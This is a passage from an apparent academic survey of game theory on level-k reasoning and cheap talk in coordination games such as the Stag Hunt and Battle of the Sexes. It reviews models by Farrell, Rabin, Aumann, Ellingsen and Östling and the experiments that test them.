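Some of the switching depends on incentives. Cooper and colleagues found that people were more likely to use a higher level when it would earn them more. In one guessing game that Camerer and colleagues analysed, the estimate of τ was about twice as high when the stakes were $4 per person per round as when they were $1, though only 14 people played for $4. A person's measured level therefore partly reflects how much thought she believes the game deserves.

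### The choice of level 0

Another objection is that researchers can choose level 0 to suit their results. In the Stag Hunt, every higher level chooses Hare only because level 0 chooses at random. If level 0 chose Stag more than seven times in eight, every higher level would choose Stag. Schipper and Zhou therefore insist that researchers fix the starting belief before they look at the data. Otherwise the model predicts nothing beyond what rationalizability already predicts, and the levels it assigns to people mean little.

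Researchers change their assumptions about level 0 from one kind of game to another. In hide-and-seek games, one player tries to match the other's choice from a set of labelled options, and the other tries to avoid a match. According to Georganas and colleagues, a level-k model fits these games well, but the fit seems to depend on assuming that level 0 prefers the options that stand out. For games with messages, Crawford uses a level 0 who tells the truth. Each choice is reasonable, but changing level 0 between games gives the model a good deal of freedom. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by using a random level 0 throughout when they work out what each level should choose in their games.

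Random choice is an odd starting point for a team, because colleagues usually have some idea of what the others tend to do. If two hunters each start by believing the other nearly always goes for the stag, they will both choose Stag at every level. In that case, their shared history explains their success, and the levels of reasoning add nothing to the explanation.

### Knowing who thinks further

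A player's choice also depends on how far she thinks her partner will reason. *Coordination and Sophistication* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2022) uses this to explain how two people can coordinate in the Battle of the Sexes without talking. In their model, each further step of reasoning takes more effort, and a player stops when the most she could gain from another step is less than the effort.

Suppose a player values meeting at her favourite place at r and meeting at her partner's favourite at 1. If she has so far concluded that she should insist, she can gain at most 1 by changing her mind. If she has concluded that she should give way, she could gain r by changing it. When r is large, she therefore tends to keep thinking until she finds a reason to insist.

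Two players who consider themselves equally sophisticated will each choose their own favourite and fail to coordinate. But if they agree that one of them is more sophisticated, she will expect the other to choose his favourite, and she will choose it too. This works even if they are wrong about who is more sophisticated.

To test this, Alaoui and colleagues gave participants a set of reasoning problems, including a version of the dirty faces game, and labelled each participant by score. High and low scorers then played the Battle of the Sexes with partners from both groups. Meeting at a player's own favourite place was worth 51 or 70 to that player, and meeting at the partner's favourite was worth 50. High scorers gave way more often to low scorers than to each other, especially when the favourite was worth 70. Low scorers played much the same way against both groups. Mixed pairs coordinated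 more often than pairs with the same label, and the extra meetings were at the low scorer's favourite.

The labels might have helped just by distinguishing the players. To check this, Alaoui and colleagues used a second version of the game, in which both players could lose points if both insisted. Their model predicts that in this version high scorers will give way less to low scorers than to each other. If people had adopted a rule that the low scorer gets his way, the change in payoffs should not have mattered, but the results did not fit such a rule.

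## One round of messages before acting

The hunters in the Stag Hunt could tell each other what they plan to do, but their promises would be cheap talk, so each listener would have to decide whether to believe them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two common views of such promises: some economists doubt that anyone has a reason to tell the truth in cheap talk, and others assume that talking leads players to the best equilibrium.

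### When to believe a stated intention

Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to have dinner together and are about to leave work in separate cars. Their town has three good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Before she drives off, Susan says she is going to the second restaurant.

Roberto can ask whether Susan would really go there if she thought he believed her. She would, because she would expect to find him there. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out when she thinks the listener believes it. Roberto can also ask whether Susan would want him to believe her if she were going somewhere else. She would not, because he would then go to the wrong place. This makes the message self-signalling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. Farrell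 and Rabin consider a message with both properties highly credible. Such a message can also lead to a better outcome than relying on an obvious meeting place. If both drove to the station because everyone knows it, they would meet but have a worse dinner.

Some promises have neither property. Two business partners in a prisoner's dilemma would both gain if both worked hard, but each does better by slacking, whatever the other does. A partner who promises to work hard has no incentive to keep her word, and she wants the other to believe her whether or not she means it.

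Even a credible message has no effect if the listener ignores it. If Roberto ignores everything Susan says, she may as well speak at random, and if she speaks at random, he is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd when people share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. In their view, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

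### Aumann's objection

In the Stag Hunt, "I will hunt stag" is self-committing. If Ana says it and thinks that Ben believes her, she expects him to hunt stag, so she should hunt stag too. But Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that the message tells Ben nothing. With the payoffs used above, his argument is as follows:

1. If Ana plans to hunt stag, she wants Ben to hunt stag, because she then gets 9 instead of 0.
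2. If she plans to hunt hare, she still wants Ben to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7.
3. She will therefore say "stag" whatever she plans, as long as saying it might make him more likely to hunt stag.
4. Ben can work this out, so he knows that he would hear the same words in either case.
5. The words therefore give him no reason to change his mind about what she will do.

In other words, the message is self-committing but not self-signalling. The same reasoning applies if both hunters make the promise, so Aumann concluded that even an agreement to hunt stag would not enforce itself. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports that the argument persuaded the game theorist John Harsanyi to stop using payoff dominance to choose between equilibria and to rely on risk dominance alone.

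Farrell had discussed the argument in a 1988 paper. He found it compelling if Ana decides what to hunt before deciding what to say, but thought the matter unclear if she speaks first. If she says "stag" and expects Ben to believe her, she does better by hunting stag, which gives her 9, than by hunting hare, which gives her 8. She will say "stag" and hunt hare only if she expects her message to make Ben more likely to hunt stag, but not likely enough for her to hunt stag too. Suppose she thinks it raises the chance that he hunts stag from 50 to 80 per cent. Her average payoff from hunting hare then rises from 7.5 to 7.8, so she gains by sending the message. Hunting stag would give her an average of only 7.2, and is the better choice only if the chance that Ben hunts stag is above 7/8.

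The disagreement is therefore about how much confidence a promise creates. Charness considers both positions internally consistent, since a promise is worth keeping if the speaker expects the listener to believe it. Farrell and Rabin take Aumann's argument seriously but suspect that talk will still help a good deal in getting the hunters to choose the stag.

*Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) formally supports Aumann's argument. Lo assumes that the players share a language, so a listener may ignore a message but never takes it to mean the opposite. Lo then repeatedly eliminates choices that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. If messages are both self-committing and self-signalling, only coordinated play survives, and the speaker gets the equilibrium she prefers. In a game like the Stag Hunt, the process stops after the first round, which eliminates every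 message except the promise to cooperate. Every speaker makes that promise, so the listener still does not know what the speaker will do.

### Level-k reasoning with messages

Ellingsen and Östling reach a more definite answer by adding one round of messages to the level-k model. Their level-0 player chooses an action at random, truthfully announces it, and ignores any message she receives. Players at higher levels choose the messages and actions that they expect to give them the highest payoff. If two messages have the same expected payoff, they tell the truth.

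Suppose first that only one hunter speaks. A level-1 speaker thinks the listener will choose at random no matter what she says. So she hunts hare, as she would without talking, and says so because she has nothing to gain from lying. A level-1 listener thinks the speaker is at level 0 and therefore honest, so he hunts whatever she says she will hunt.

A level-2 speaker expects a level-1 listener, who will believe her. She can get 7 by saying "hare" and hunting hare, 8 by saying "stag" and hunting hare, or 9 by saying "stag" and hunting stag, so she chooses the last. A level-2 listener expects a level-1 speaker, who would say "hare". If he hears "stag", he concludes that the speaker must be at level 0 and telling the truth, so he hunts stag too. He is right to trust her, but wrong to think she hasn't reasoned about the game. Players at higher levels make the same choices.

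If both hunters speak at once, a level-1 hunter again does what her partner says he will do. She cannot predict what he will say, so she has no truthful message to send and picks one at random. A level-2 hunter expects her partner to follow her message, so she says "stag" and hunts stag whatever she hears. Hunters at all higher levels do the same.

The table shows the results for players at level 1 and above. Without talk, all these pairs would hunt hare.

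| Pair | One-way talk | Two-way talk |
|---|---|---|
| Both at level 1 | Both hunt hare | All four outcomes equally likely |
| Speaker at level 1, listener higher | Both hunt hare | Both hunt stag |
| Speaker higher, listener at level 1 | Both hunt stag | Both hunt stag |
| Both at level 2 or above | Both hunt stag | Both hunt stag |

If a share p of the population is at level 1 and the rest are higher, the average payoff is 7 without talk, 9 − 2p with one-way talk and 9 − 3p² with two-way talk. Two-way talk is better than one-way talk when fewer than two thirds of players are at level 1. If everyone is at level 1, two-way talk yields 6, which is less than the 7 they get without talk.

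Aumann's second step still holds in this model, because every hunter who understands the game wants her partner to hunt stag. But speakers at level 2 and above are certain the listener will believe them, so they have no reason to break the promise.

### How a message can replace steps of reasoning

Ellingsen and Östling prove that one round of talk, by one or both players, always leads to the best outcome in two-player common-interest games if both players take at least two steps of reasoning. A level-1 listener believes what he hears and responds as well as he can. A level-2 speaker can therefore get the best outcome by announcing her part in it and then doing it. She has no reason to lie, because every other outcome is worse for her.

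The saving is large in the High Risk game, which the philosopher Margaret Gilbert devised:

| | Z | Y | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| V | 4, 3 | 2, 4 | −50, −50 |
| U | 2, 4 | −50, −50 | 5, 5 |

(U, X) is the best outcome for both players and the only equilibrium in which neither randomises. But U and X are both dangerous, because either can lead to a loss of 50. A level-1 player therefore takes the safe option, which is W for the row player and Z for the column player. The choices at higher levels follow from there:

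| Level | Row player | Column player | Payoffs if both are at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | Z | 3, 3 |
| 2 | V | X | −50, −50 |
| 3 | U | Y | −50, −50 |
| 4 | W | X | 4, 4 |
| 5 or more | U | X | 5, 5 |

Without talk, two players need five steps of reasoning each to reach the best outcome, and those who take two or three do far worse than those who take one. With talk, two steps are enough. A level-2 row player says she will choose U and does so, because she expects her partner to believe her and choose X. If the column player speaks instead, he announces X for the same reason.

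A single message thus replaces three steps of reasoning, so a team that talks in this game needs to reason less about teammates. Konan and colleagues instead present communication and such reasoning as things that good teams combine. Ellingsen and Östling cite a 2004 experiment by Anthony Burton and Martin Sefton in which people often failed to coordinate when they played the High Risk game once, but learned to choose the equilibrium after several practice rounds with the same partner.

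### Honesty and doubt

Players in the model have the weakest possible preference for honesty, since they tell the truth only when they would gain nothing by lying. Without this preference, level-0 messages would reveal nothing about level-0 actions, so level-1 players would ignore them, and players at every higher level would act as if nobody had spoken. Ellingsen and Östling defend the assumption on the grounds that many people in experiments value honesty to some degree, and that talk does change what people do.

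The speaker's certainty about what her partner will do matters as much as her honesty. Ellingsen and Östling repeat the analysis with the cognitive hierarchy model in *Appendix 3*, an online supplement to their paper. If τ, the average number of reasoning steps, is 1.5, a level-2 speaker can be at most 80 per cent sure that her partner will hunt stag, because her partner may be at level 0. That is less than the 7/8 she needs to hunt stag herself, so she hunts hare but still says "stag" to attract listeners who believe her.

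A level-3 listener takes such speakers into account. If he hears "stag", he thinks there is only about a 31 per cent chance that the speaker means it, so he hunts hare. Speakers at level 3 and above also say "stag" and hunt hare. Aumann described this behaviour, and with his payoffs the model predicts it for players at level 3 and above when τ is between 0.547 and 1.646. Camerer and colleagues' median estimate of τ, 1.55, is in that range.

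Two-way talk solves the problem in this version of the model, because each hunter also hears from her partner. If a level-2 hunter says "stag" and hears "stag", she can be sure he will hunt stag, because a level-0 partner is telling the truth and a level-1 partner will do what she said. She therefore hunts stag if he says "stag" and hare if he says "hare", and players at higher levels do the same.

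Talk can also make coordination worse, even in a team. Two level-1 players in Hi-Lo would both choose High without talking. If both send messages at the same time, each picks a message at random and then follows the other's, so they make different choices half the time. Their average payoff falls from 2 to 0.75.

Where interests differ, speakers may lie. Ellingsen and Östling give this example, which is not a common-interest game:

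| | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| W | 3, 2 | 4, 0 |
| X | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

W is always better for the row player. Without talk, everyone at level 1 or above reaches the equilibrium (W, Y). If the row player can speak first, at level 1 she says truthfully that she will choose W. At level 2, she expects the column player to believe her, so she says "X" but chooses W, hoping that he will choose Z and she will get 4. A column player at level 1 or 2 believes her, chooses Z and gets nothing. He ignores the message and chooses Y only at level 3.

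### Experiments with the Stag Hunt

Researchers have tested these predictions by letting some pairs send messages before a Stag Hunt. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992) compared one-way talk, two-way talk and silence. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested two-way talk with different payoffs, and Charness tested one-way talk. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared one-way talk with letting one player see what the other had done in the previous round. Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005), in *Communication and Efficiency in Coordination Game Experiments*, studied both one-way and two-way talk.

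In most of these experiments, players could only say which action they intended to take, and they changed partners between rounds. The table shows how often both players in a pair hunted stag. The figures for Russell Cooper's and Burton's experiments come from Ellingsen and Östling.

| Experiment | Who spoke | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell Cooper and colleagues | One player | 0% | 53% |
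| Russell Cooper and colleagues | Both | 0% | 91% |
| Clark and colleagues, Game I | Both | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, Game II | Both | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | One player | 16% | 86% |
| Duffy and Feltovich | One player | 36% | 76% |
| Burton and colleagues | One player | – | 52% |
| Burton and colleagues | Both | – | 34% |

Duffy and Feltovich report that, with talk, the share of players who hunted stag rose from 61 to 84 per cent and the share of pairs who made the same choice rose from 51 to 84 per cent. These figures imply that both players hunted stag in 36 per cent of pairs without talk and 76 per cent with it, as shown in the table. By the same calculation, both hunted stag in 59 per cent of pairs in which one player saw the other's previous action, so talk helped more than seeing past behaviour.

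### What the payoffs change

Clark and colleagues designed their games to test Aumann's objection. In all three, each hunter gets 1,000 if both hunt stag, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. The games differ only in what a hare is worth:

| | Game I | Game II | Game III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from Hare if partner hunts stag | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| Payoff from Hare if partner hunts hare | 800 | 700 | 900 |
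| Confidence in partner needed to hunt stag | 80% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Share of messages promising Stag | 86% | 81% | About half |
| Pairs who both promised Stag and both kept the promise | 93% | 25% | 72% |

In Game I, which uses the same payoffs as Russell Cooper's experiment, a player who has decided to hunt hare earns the same whatever her partner does. She has no reason to mislead him, so Aumann's objection does not apply. In Game II, she earns 200 more if he hunts stag, so the objection applies. Players made almost as many promises in Game II as in Game I but kept far fewer of them. In Game II, talk even increased the share of pairs who made different choices, from 27 to 47 per cent.

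The payoffs in Game III encourage honesty, because a player who hunts hare wants her partner to do the same. But a believable message helps a team reach the best outcome only if someone proposes that outcome, and only about half the messages promised Stag. Most players used talk to settle on the hare. Clark and colleagues suspect that 900 was too close to 1,000 to make the stag worth trying for.

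These results seem to favour Aumann, but Charness's results do not. Charness ran his experiment in Barcelona with three sets of payoffs. Aumann's objection applied to all three, and one was Aumann's example multiplied by ten. The speaker marked her intended action on a slip of paper, which an experimenter passed to the listener. Speakers promised Stag in 315 of 330 pairings, and both players hunted stag in 282 of those 315. With Aumann's payoffs, both hunted stag in 77 of 90 pairings.

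Charness also ran one-way talk with the payoffs from Clark's Game II, and both players hunted stag 84 per cent of the time. So the payoffs alone cannot explain why so few pairs succeeded in Clark and colleagues' Manchester experiment. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that people may trust a written note more than a computer message, or that students in the two experiments expected different things of their partners. He could rule out that people simply feel bound by what they write, because in a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of slips, speakers promised to cooperate 71 times and did so only 7 times.

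In another version, Charness tested Farrell's point about the order of decisions. Speakers had to choose their action before they wrote the message, and listeners knew this. Both players then hunted stag in only 38 per cent of pairings. Speakers still promised Stag 82 per cent of the time, but they had chosen it in only 57 per cent of those cases. Charness notes that standard theory gives no reason for the order to matter, and suggests that choosing the action first draws attention to the speaker's motive for lying. The six groups varied greatly, though. Nearly everyone hunted stag in two of them and hare in two others.

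### How well the models fit

The two versions of the level-k account make different predictions, and each has some support. Burton and colleagues recorded what some participants planned to say and how they would respond to each possible message. By far the most common plan was to say "stag" and then do what the partner said. In the simpler model, only half of level-1 players would follow this plan, while in the cognitive hierarchy everyone at level 2 or above would. Ellingsen and Östling accept that the cognitive hierarchy fits these data better.

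One-way talk favours the simpler model over the cognitive hierarchy. With Aumann's payoffs and τ at 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy predicts that only level-0 speakers ever hunt stag, so about one speaker in nine should. In the Barcelona experiment with those payoffs, 79 of 90 did. The simpler model can fit this result if most people take at least two steps of reasoning.

Neither model explains the mixed results for two-way talk. Agranov's review of the experiments, *Communication in Games*, finds that one-way talk is highly effective in Stag Hunts where both players gain equally from the better equilibrium, while the effect of two-way talk varies more from study to study. Burton and colleagues found that most players used messages in the intuitive way, but a significant minority misrepresented their intentions. Some sessions with such players ended with people saying "stag" and hunting hare,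 as Aumann would expect.

Most of these experiments are also an imperfect test of the level-k account, which describes how people play a game for the first time. Participants usually played for ten rounds or more, so a few early disappointments could lead a whole session to abandon the stag. *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?* (Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström, 2018) reports a more direct test, in which participants played eight different games once each, with one-way messages before each game. People used messages both to coordinate and to deceive. Messages changed beliefs and choices even in games that repeated elimination reduces to a single outcome, which supports the idea that people listen because they doubt each other's rationality. Equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy together explained many of the patterns, but Ellingsen and colleagues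 found the behaviour of sophisticated speakers especially hard to fit to any existing model.

Sometimes having the option to send a message is enough to get players to hunt stag. Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, used Russell Cooper's payoffs but let both players choose whether to pay a small fee to send a message. From the first round on, players most often sent nothing and hunted stag. A hunter can get 800 from a hare without paying, so if she pays for a message, she must be hoping for the 1,000 from a stag. Her partner can work this out and join her. Two hunters who both expected to hunt hare could therefore do better if either of them paid, so silence is stable only if both already expect the stag. When the fee was more than a player could gain by hunting stag instead of hare, people hunted hare. Blume and colleagues say that level-k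 reasoning cannot account for these results.

Simple statements of intention do not always help. Agranov's own experiments show that talk helps much less when only one player gains from moving to the better equilibrium. In *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, Dugar and Shahriar (2018) found no improvement in Stag Hunts when players could only state their intentions. When players could write whatever they liked, most of them gave their partner a reason to hunt stag.

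## More rounds, more speakers and free conversation

When Ana and Ben have each texted the name of their own favourite café, they need another round of messages, but they may both repeat themselves. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, worked out how much further rounds help in situations like this. His example was two firms each deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. The firms talk first, and they settle the matter if one says "In" and the other says "Out".

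Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that the example needs the unusual assumption that a firm staying out would rather have its rival enter than have nobody enter. This assumption is natural in a team, where someone who leaves a job to a colleague still wants the colleague to do it.

### How much repeated talk can achieve

Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, sets out the rules of Farrell's model. For Ana and Ben, they are as follows:

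1. In each round, both say at the same time where they intend to go.
2. The first time they name the same café, they stop talking and go there.
3. They ignore any round in which they name different cafés.
4. If they never name the same café, they act as if they had not talked.

Because the players' roles are symmetric, Farrell assumes that both insist on their own favourite with the same probability. Suppose that the payoffs are those of the Battle of the Sexes, with 2 for meeting at one's own favourite café and 1 for meeting at the other's. Let v be a player's average payoff if the current round fails, and let q be the probability that the partner insists. A player who insists gets 2 if the partner gives way and v if the partner insists too, which averages 2(1 − q) + vq. A player who gives way gets 1 if the partner insists and v if the partner also gives way, which averages q + v(1 − q).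 Players will randomise only if the two averages are equal, which gives:

q = (2 − v) / (3 − 2v)

Without any talk, each player expects a payoff of 2/3 and they meet 4/9 of the time. With one round of messages, v is therefore 2/3 and q is 4/5. They agree in that round with probability 2 × 4/5 × 1/5, or 32 per cent. The other 68 per cent of the time they guess, and meet in 4/9 of those cases, which brings the overall chance of meeting to 62 per cent. Each player's average payoff rises to 14/15. This is the new v when there are two rounds, and the same calculation repeats for each added round.

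| Two-way rounds | Chance that a player insists in the first round | Chance of agreeing in the first round | Chance of meeting | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 44.4% | 0.667 |
| 1 | 80.0% | 32.0% | 62.2% | 0.933 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 11.1% | 66.4% | 0.996 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.8% | Just under 66.7% | Just under 1 |

The second round adds only 4 percentage points, and the third adds almost nothing. A player loses little by holding out when more rounds remain, so both players nearly always insist in the early rounds, which makes those rounds almost useless.

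The chance of meeting is always below 2/3, because each meeting is worth 1.5 to a player on average and a player's average payoff stays below 1. The payoff stays below 1 because a player who gives way gets either 1 or v, and v starts below 1. If the favourite café is worth r instead of 2, the same argument gives a ceiling of 2/(1 + r), which is 95 per cent if r is 1.1 and 50 per cent if r is 3. Farrell concludes that talk cannot achieve complete coordination if there is even a small amount of conflict.

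If only Ana can speak, one message is enough to ensure that they meet. She says "Peet's", and Ben's best reply is to go there, so Ana gets 2 and Ben gets 1. Ben is still better off letting Ana decide, because two-way communication would give him less than 1 on average, however many rounds they had.

### Weaker assumptions about the players

Farrell assumes that the players are in equilibrium, so each has correct beliefs about how often the other will insist. Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, asks what talk can guarantee in any two-player game. He rejects the claims that talk always leads to an equilibrium and that it always leads to an efficient one. An equilibrium is efficient here if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. Rabin's main result is that if the players are in equilibrium and talk for long enough, each gets at least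 as much as in the efficient equilibrium he likes least. In the Battle of the Sexes that payoff is 1, the limit that Farrell's players approach.

Rabin also studied players whose beliefs need not be correct. In his theory of negotiated rationalizability, players choose best responses to their beliefs, and he adds plausible restrictions on how talk affects those beliefs. According to Crawford's survey, this still gives useful lower limits on what players can expect from unlimited talk. The theory formalizes the combination of repeated communication and rationalizability that Konan and colleagues attribute to good teams. But its results depend mostly on the restrictions on how players interpret messages, since rationalizability alone rules out nothing in the Battle of the Sexes.

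Crawford's *Let's talk it over* (2017) replaced both sets of assumptions with level-k reasoning. Suppose half the population is at level 1 and half at level 2, and they follow Ellingsen and Östling's message rules. In one two-way round, level-1 players again name a place at random and follow their partner's message, while level-2 players name their own favourite and go there. A mixed pair always meets, two level-1 players meet half the time, and two level-2 players never meet. Pairs therefore meet 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without talk.

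This is almost the same as in Farrell's model when the favourite is worth 2. But if it is worth 3, pairs in Farrell's model meet only 49 per cent of the time after one round, while the level-k figure does not change. This fits Crawford's more general conclusion that level-k players are likely to coordinate more often than players in Farrell's model unless their preferences are very close. Further rounds also help level-k players, but never guarantee a meeting.

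Crawford adds that when such players agree, they do not fully share an understanding of the agreement. In the example, the two players meet, but the level-1 player misunderstands why. She thinks she is following someone who has not thought about the game, while the level-2 player has counted on her to follow.

### Why more rounds do not help the hunters

In the Stag Hunt, both hunters prefer the same outcome and can both propose it in the first round, so there is no tie to break. If Ana believes Ben's promise to hunt stag, they don't need a second round. If she doubts it because he would say "stag" whatever he planned, she has the same reason to doubt him when he repeats it.

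Crawford finds that multiple rounds are no better than one in either equilibrium or level-k models. In equilibrium, the hunters can still all say and hunt stag or all say and hunt hare. If players use language as Rabin assumes, however, his result implies that each hunter should get at least 9 after long talk, because (Stag, Stag) is the only efficient equilibrium. Aumann's objection is a reason to doubt that hunters would treat the words as an agreement.

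### Testing repeated talk

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, compared silence with three kinds of talk, three years before they published their Stag Hunt experiment. In each message, a player could only say which action he planned to take. Agranov and Crawford's survey report how often pairs coordinated:

| Messages before acting | Pairs who coordinated |
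|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| One round, both speak | 55% |
| Three rounds, both speak | 63% |
| One round, one speaks | 95% |

The figure for play without communication comes from Agranov. Crawford puts it at 41 per cent, but cites three papers by the same team for his figures. The gain from one two-way round is therefore 7 or 14 percentage points, depending on which baseline is right.

Crawford considers the results very close to what Farrell's analysis predicts. The order of the four conditions matches, but the exact percentages in the model depend on how much more each player values their favourite, so the figures for Ana and Ben are not a direct test.

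The results do not show that the players had the correct beliefs Farrell assumes. *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results on preplay communication* (Costa-Gomes, 2002) adapted Rabin's weaker model to a limited number of rounds and added restrictions based on how people behave in experiments. The data were generally consistent with the adapted model, as were data from earlier experiments in which people bargained freely. This is modest support, because the model predicts lower limits on payoffs, which are easy to satisfy.

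### The case for a single speaker

When one player spoke in the Battle of the Sexes experiment, pairs almost always coordinated on the speaker's preferred outcome. Farrell's 1988 paper gives a reason to expect that one speaker can coordinate larger teams too. In its model, one player suggests what everyone should do, and the others believe any suggestion that would be rational for all of them to follow if they all believed it. The only other assumption is that players choose rationalizable strategies, and Farrell shows that players with identical interests must then reach an efficient equilibrium.

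The speaker doesn't have to be a player. Crawford describes an experiment by John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio in which the experimenters publicly suggested an outcome. When they suggested one of three equally good outcomes that treated the players alike, coordination rose from 40 to 98 per cent. But suggestions of an inefficient outcome succeeded only 17 to 25 per cent of the time, and suggestions of an unequal one only 16 per cent.

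A speaker who is also a player may use the position for her own benefit. In the volunteer's dilemma, someone has to do a costly task that everyone would rather leave to someone else. Agranov reports a 2016 experiment by Christoph Feldhaus and Julia Stauf in which one member of a group of three could say whether she would volunteer. Most speakers said they would not, which prompted one of the others to do it. The group was more likely to get the task done, but the speaker took all the gains.

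A single speaker also needs to be believable. In Chicken, each of two players wants to stand firm while the other backs down, and both do worst if neither backs down. A promise to stand firm is not self-signalling, because the speaker wants the listener to back down even if she plans to back down herself. This may explain why one-way messages raised coordination in Chicken only from 48 to 53 per cent in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment.

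In these experiments, the researchers chose who would speak. A real team has to choose its own speaker, and its members may disagree about that too. Two people who can't agree on a café, for example, may also disagree about which of them should pick it. They can avoid this by assigning the role in advance or taking turns.

### Groups that depend on their weakest member

In the weak-link game, each member of a group chooses how much effort to make, and everyone's pay depends on the lowest effort. It is a Stag Hunt with more players and more actions. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, used groups of nine who played for eight rounds. Efforts ran from 1 to 7, and in each round a player earned:

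$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. Everyone choosing the same number, from 1 to 7, is an equilibrium. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

A player in such a group must be very confident in the others to choose 7. Suppose she thinks each of the other eight will independently choose 7 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Choosing 7 has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 only if p⁸ > ½, so she must be about 92 per cent sure that each person will choose 7. With one partner, she would need to be only 50 per cent sure.

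This is a reason for everyone to speak. Even if a member is certain that one colleague will keep his promise to choose 7, she must still be about 91 per cent sure of each of the other seven for 7 to be worth choosing. It also helps if everyone hears all the promises, because a member who hasn't heard them may choose a low effort to be safe, and the others have to allow for that. In Blume and Ortmann's experiment, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 before each round, and a screen then showed everyone how many players had sent each number.

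They also ran a version in which earnings depended on the group's median effort, so one low choice did not lower everyone's pay. Each player earned most by choosing an effort at or near the median. The table compares the two versions, with average earnings calculated from the figures for each group.

| | Lowest effort, silent | Lowest effort, with messages | Median effort, silent | Median effort, with messages |
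|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players choosing 7 in the first round | About 80% | About 80% | 29% | 54% |
| Groups in which most players chose 7 at the end | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Average earnings over eight rounds | $4.44 | $7.60 | $8.76 | $9.75 |

Messages helped most groups in the weak-link game keep their efforts high. They did not make people start higher, since most silent players also chose 7 at first. But in three of the four silent groups, someone chose 1 in the first round and the others quickly lowered their efforts. Players in every silent group earned less on average than the $5.60 each would have received if everyone had chosen 1 throughout.

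The criterion for success at the end, a majority choosing 7, is lenient because one member who chooses 1 can still hurt the group. Only one of the eight groups with messages earned the maximum of $10.40 per player. There were also few groups, and the difference in success between silent and talking groups was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Most players did what they announced. In the first round of the weak-link game, 86 per cent of those who announced 7 chose it. In the two groups that failed, many players announced 7 and chose less, while others announced 1 and chose it. Aumann's objection applies here because a player who plans to choose 4 loses nothing, and may gain, by persuading the others to choose 7. In the median version, the same player would do best if the median were 5, so she has no reason to announce a number as high as 7.

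About half of the players changed their message at least once over the eight rounds. Blume and Ortmann suggest that players may have used messages to negotiate, trying a new one in the hope of influencing the group. Unlike Farrell's players, Blume and Ortmann's had to act and see the result before they could talk again.

It is unclear whether everyone needs to speak. By Farrell's argument, one person could raise all the players' confidence at once by proposing that everyone choose 7, and some experiments have found that messages from a leader help. Agranov's review concludes that there is too little evidence to say which way of communicating works best in weak-link games.

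### A manager and two subordinates

Everyone in the weak-link game knows which outcome is best and wants it. Brandts and Cooper (2021), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, studied a harder problem, in which a manager has two subordinates who know more than she does and want different things. In one of their examples, a firm saves money if its employees all use the same software, but each employee prefers the program she already knows, and the employees know more about the programs than their boss does.

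In the experiment, the best common choice for the group changed over time, and only the subordinates knew what it was. There was also a safe choice, which let the subordinates coordinate and gave them equal payoffs but usually earned the group less than it could have. Groups stayed together for many rounds, so subordinates could take turns getting their favourite choice.

Brandts and Cooper varied who made the decision and who could talk to whom. In some groups the two subordinates chose for themselves, either after talking to each other or with advice from the manager. In others they sent messages to the manager, who chose for both. The study also varied whether groups could write whatever they liked or send only fixed messages.

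Groups earned significantly more than the safe choice only when the manager decided after a free chat among all three, and they then achieved about half of the possible gains. When subordinates decided for themselves after a free chat, they coordinated almost perfectly but too often settled for the safe choice. The manager's advice made them more likely to agree on the best choice but less likely to agree at all, and the two effects cancelled out.

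Standard theory predicts that the manager will learn nothing, because each subordinate gains by misleading her. When subordinates could only report which choice was best, they lied in the ways other experiments have found. In the free chat, they almost never lied. If one did, the other often pointed it out to the manager. Brandts and Cooper suspect that this is why lies were rare, but say more work is needed to be sure.

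The result supports letting everyone hear everyone, because a subordinate can correct a colleague's false report only if she sees it. This is a different reason than in the weak-link game. The result also shows that a team may need many speakers but one decision-maker. The subordinates provided the information, and the manager decided which of them would get her way.

Fixed messages between subordinates had little effect compared with silence. Brandts and Cooper had expected them to work better than the three rounds of messages in the Battle of the Sexes experiment, because the same people played together repeatedly and had a safe choice.

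### What free conversation adds

In *Communication and Cooperation*, Cooper and Kühn let people exchange a few fixed messages over more rounds in a game where cooperation is possible in equilibrium. The extra rounds made it easier to reach an agreement but did not increase cooperation, so Cooper and Kühn concluded that such messages are not a good substitute for chat.

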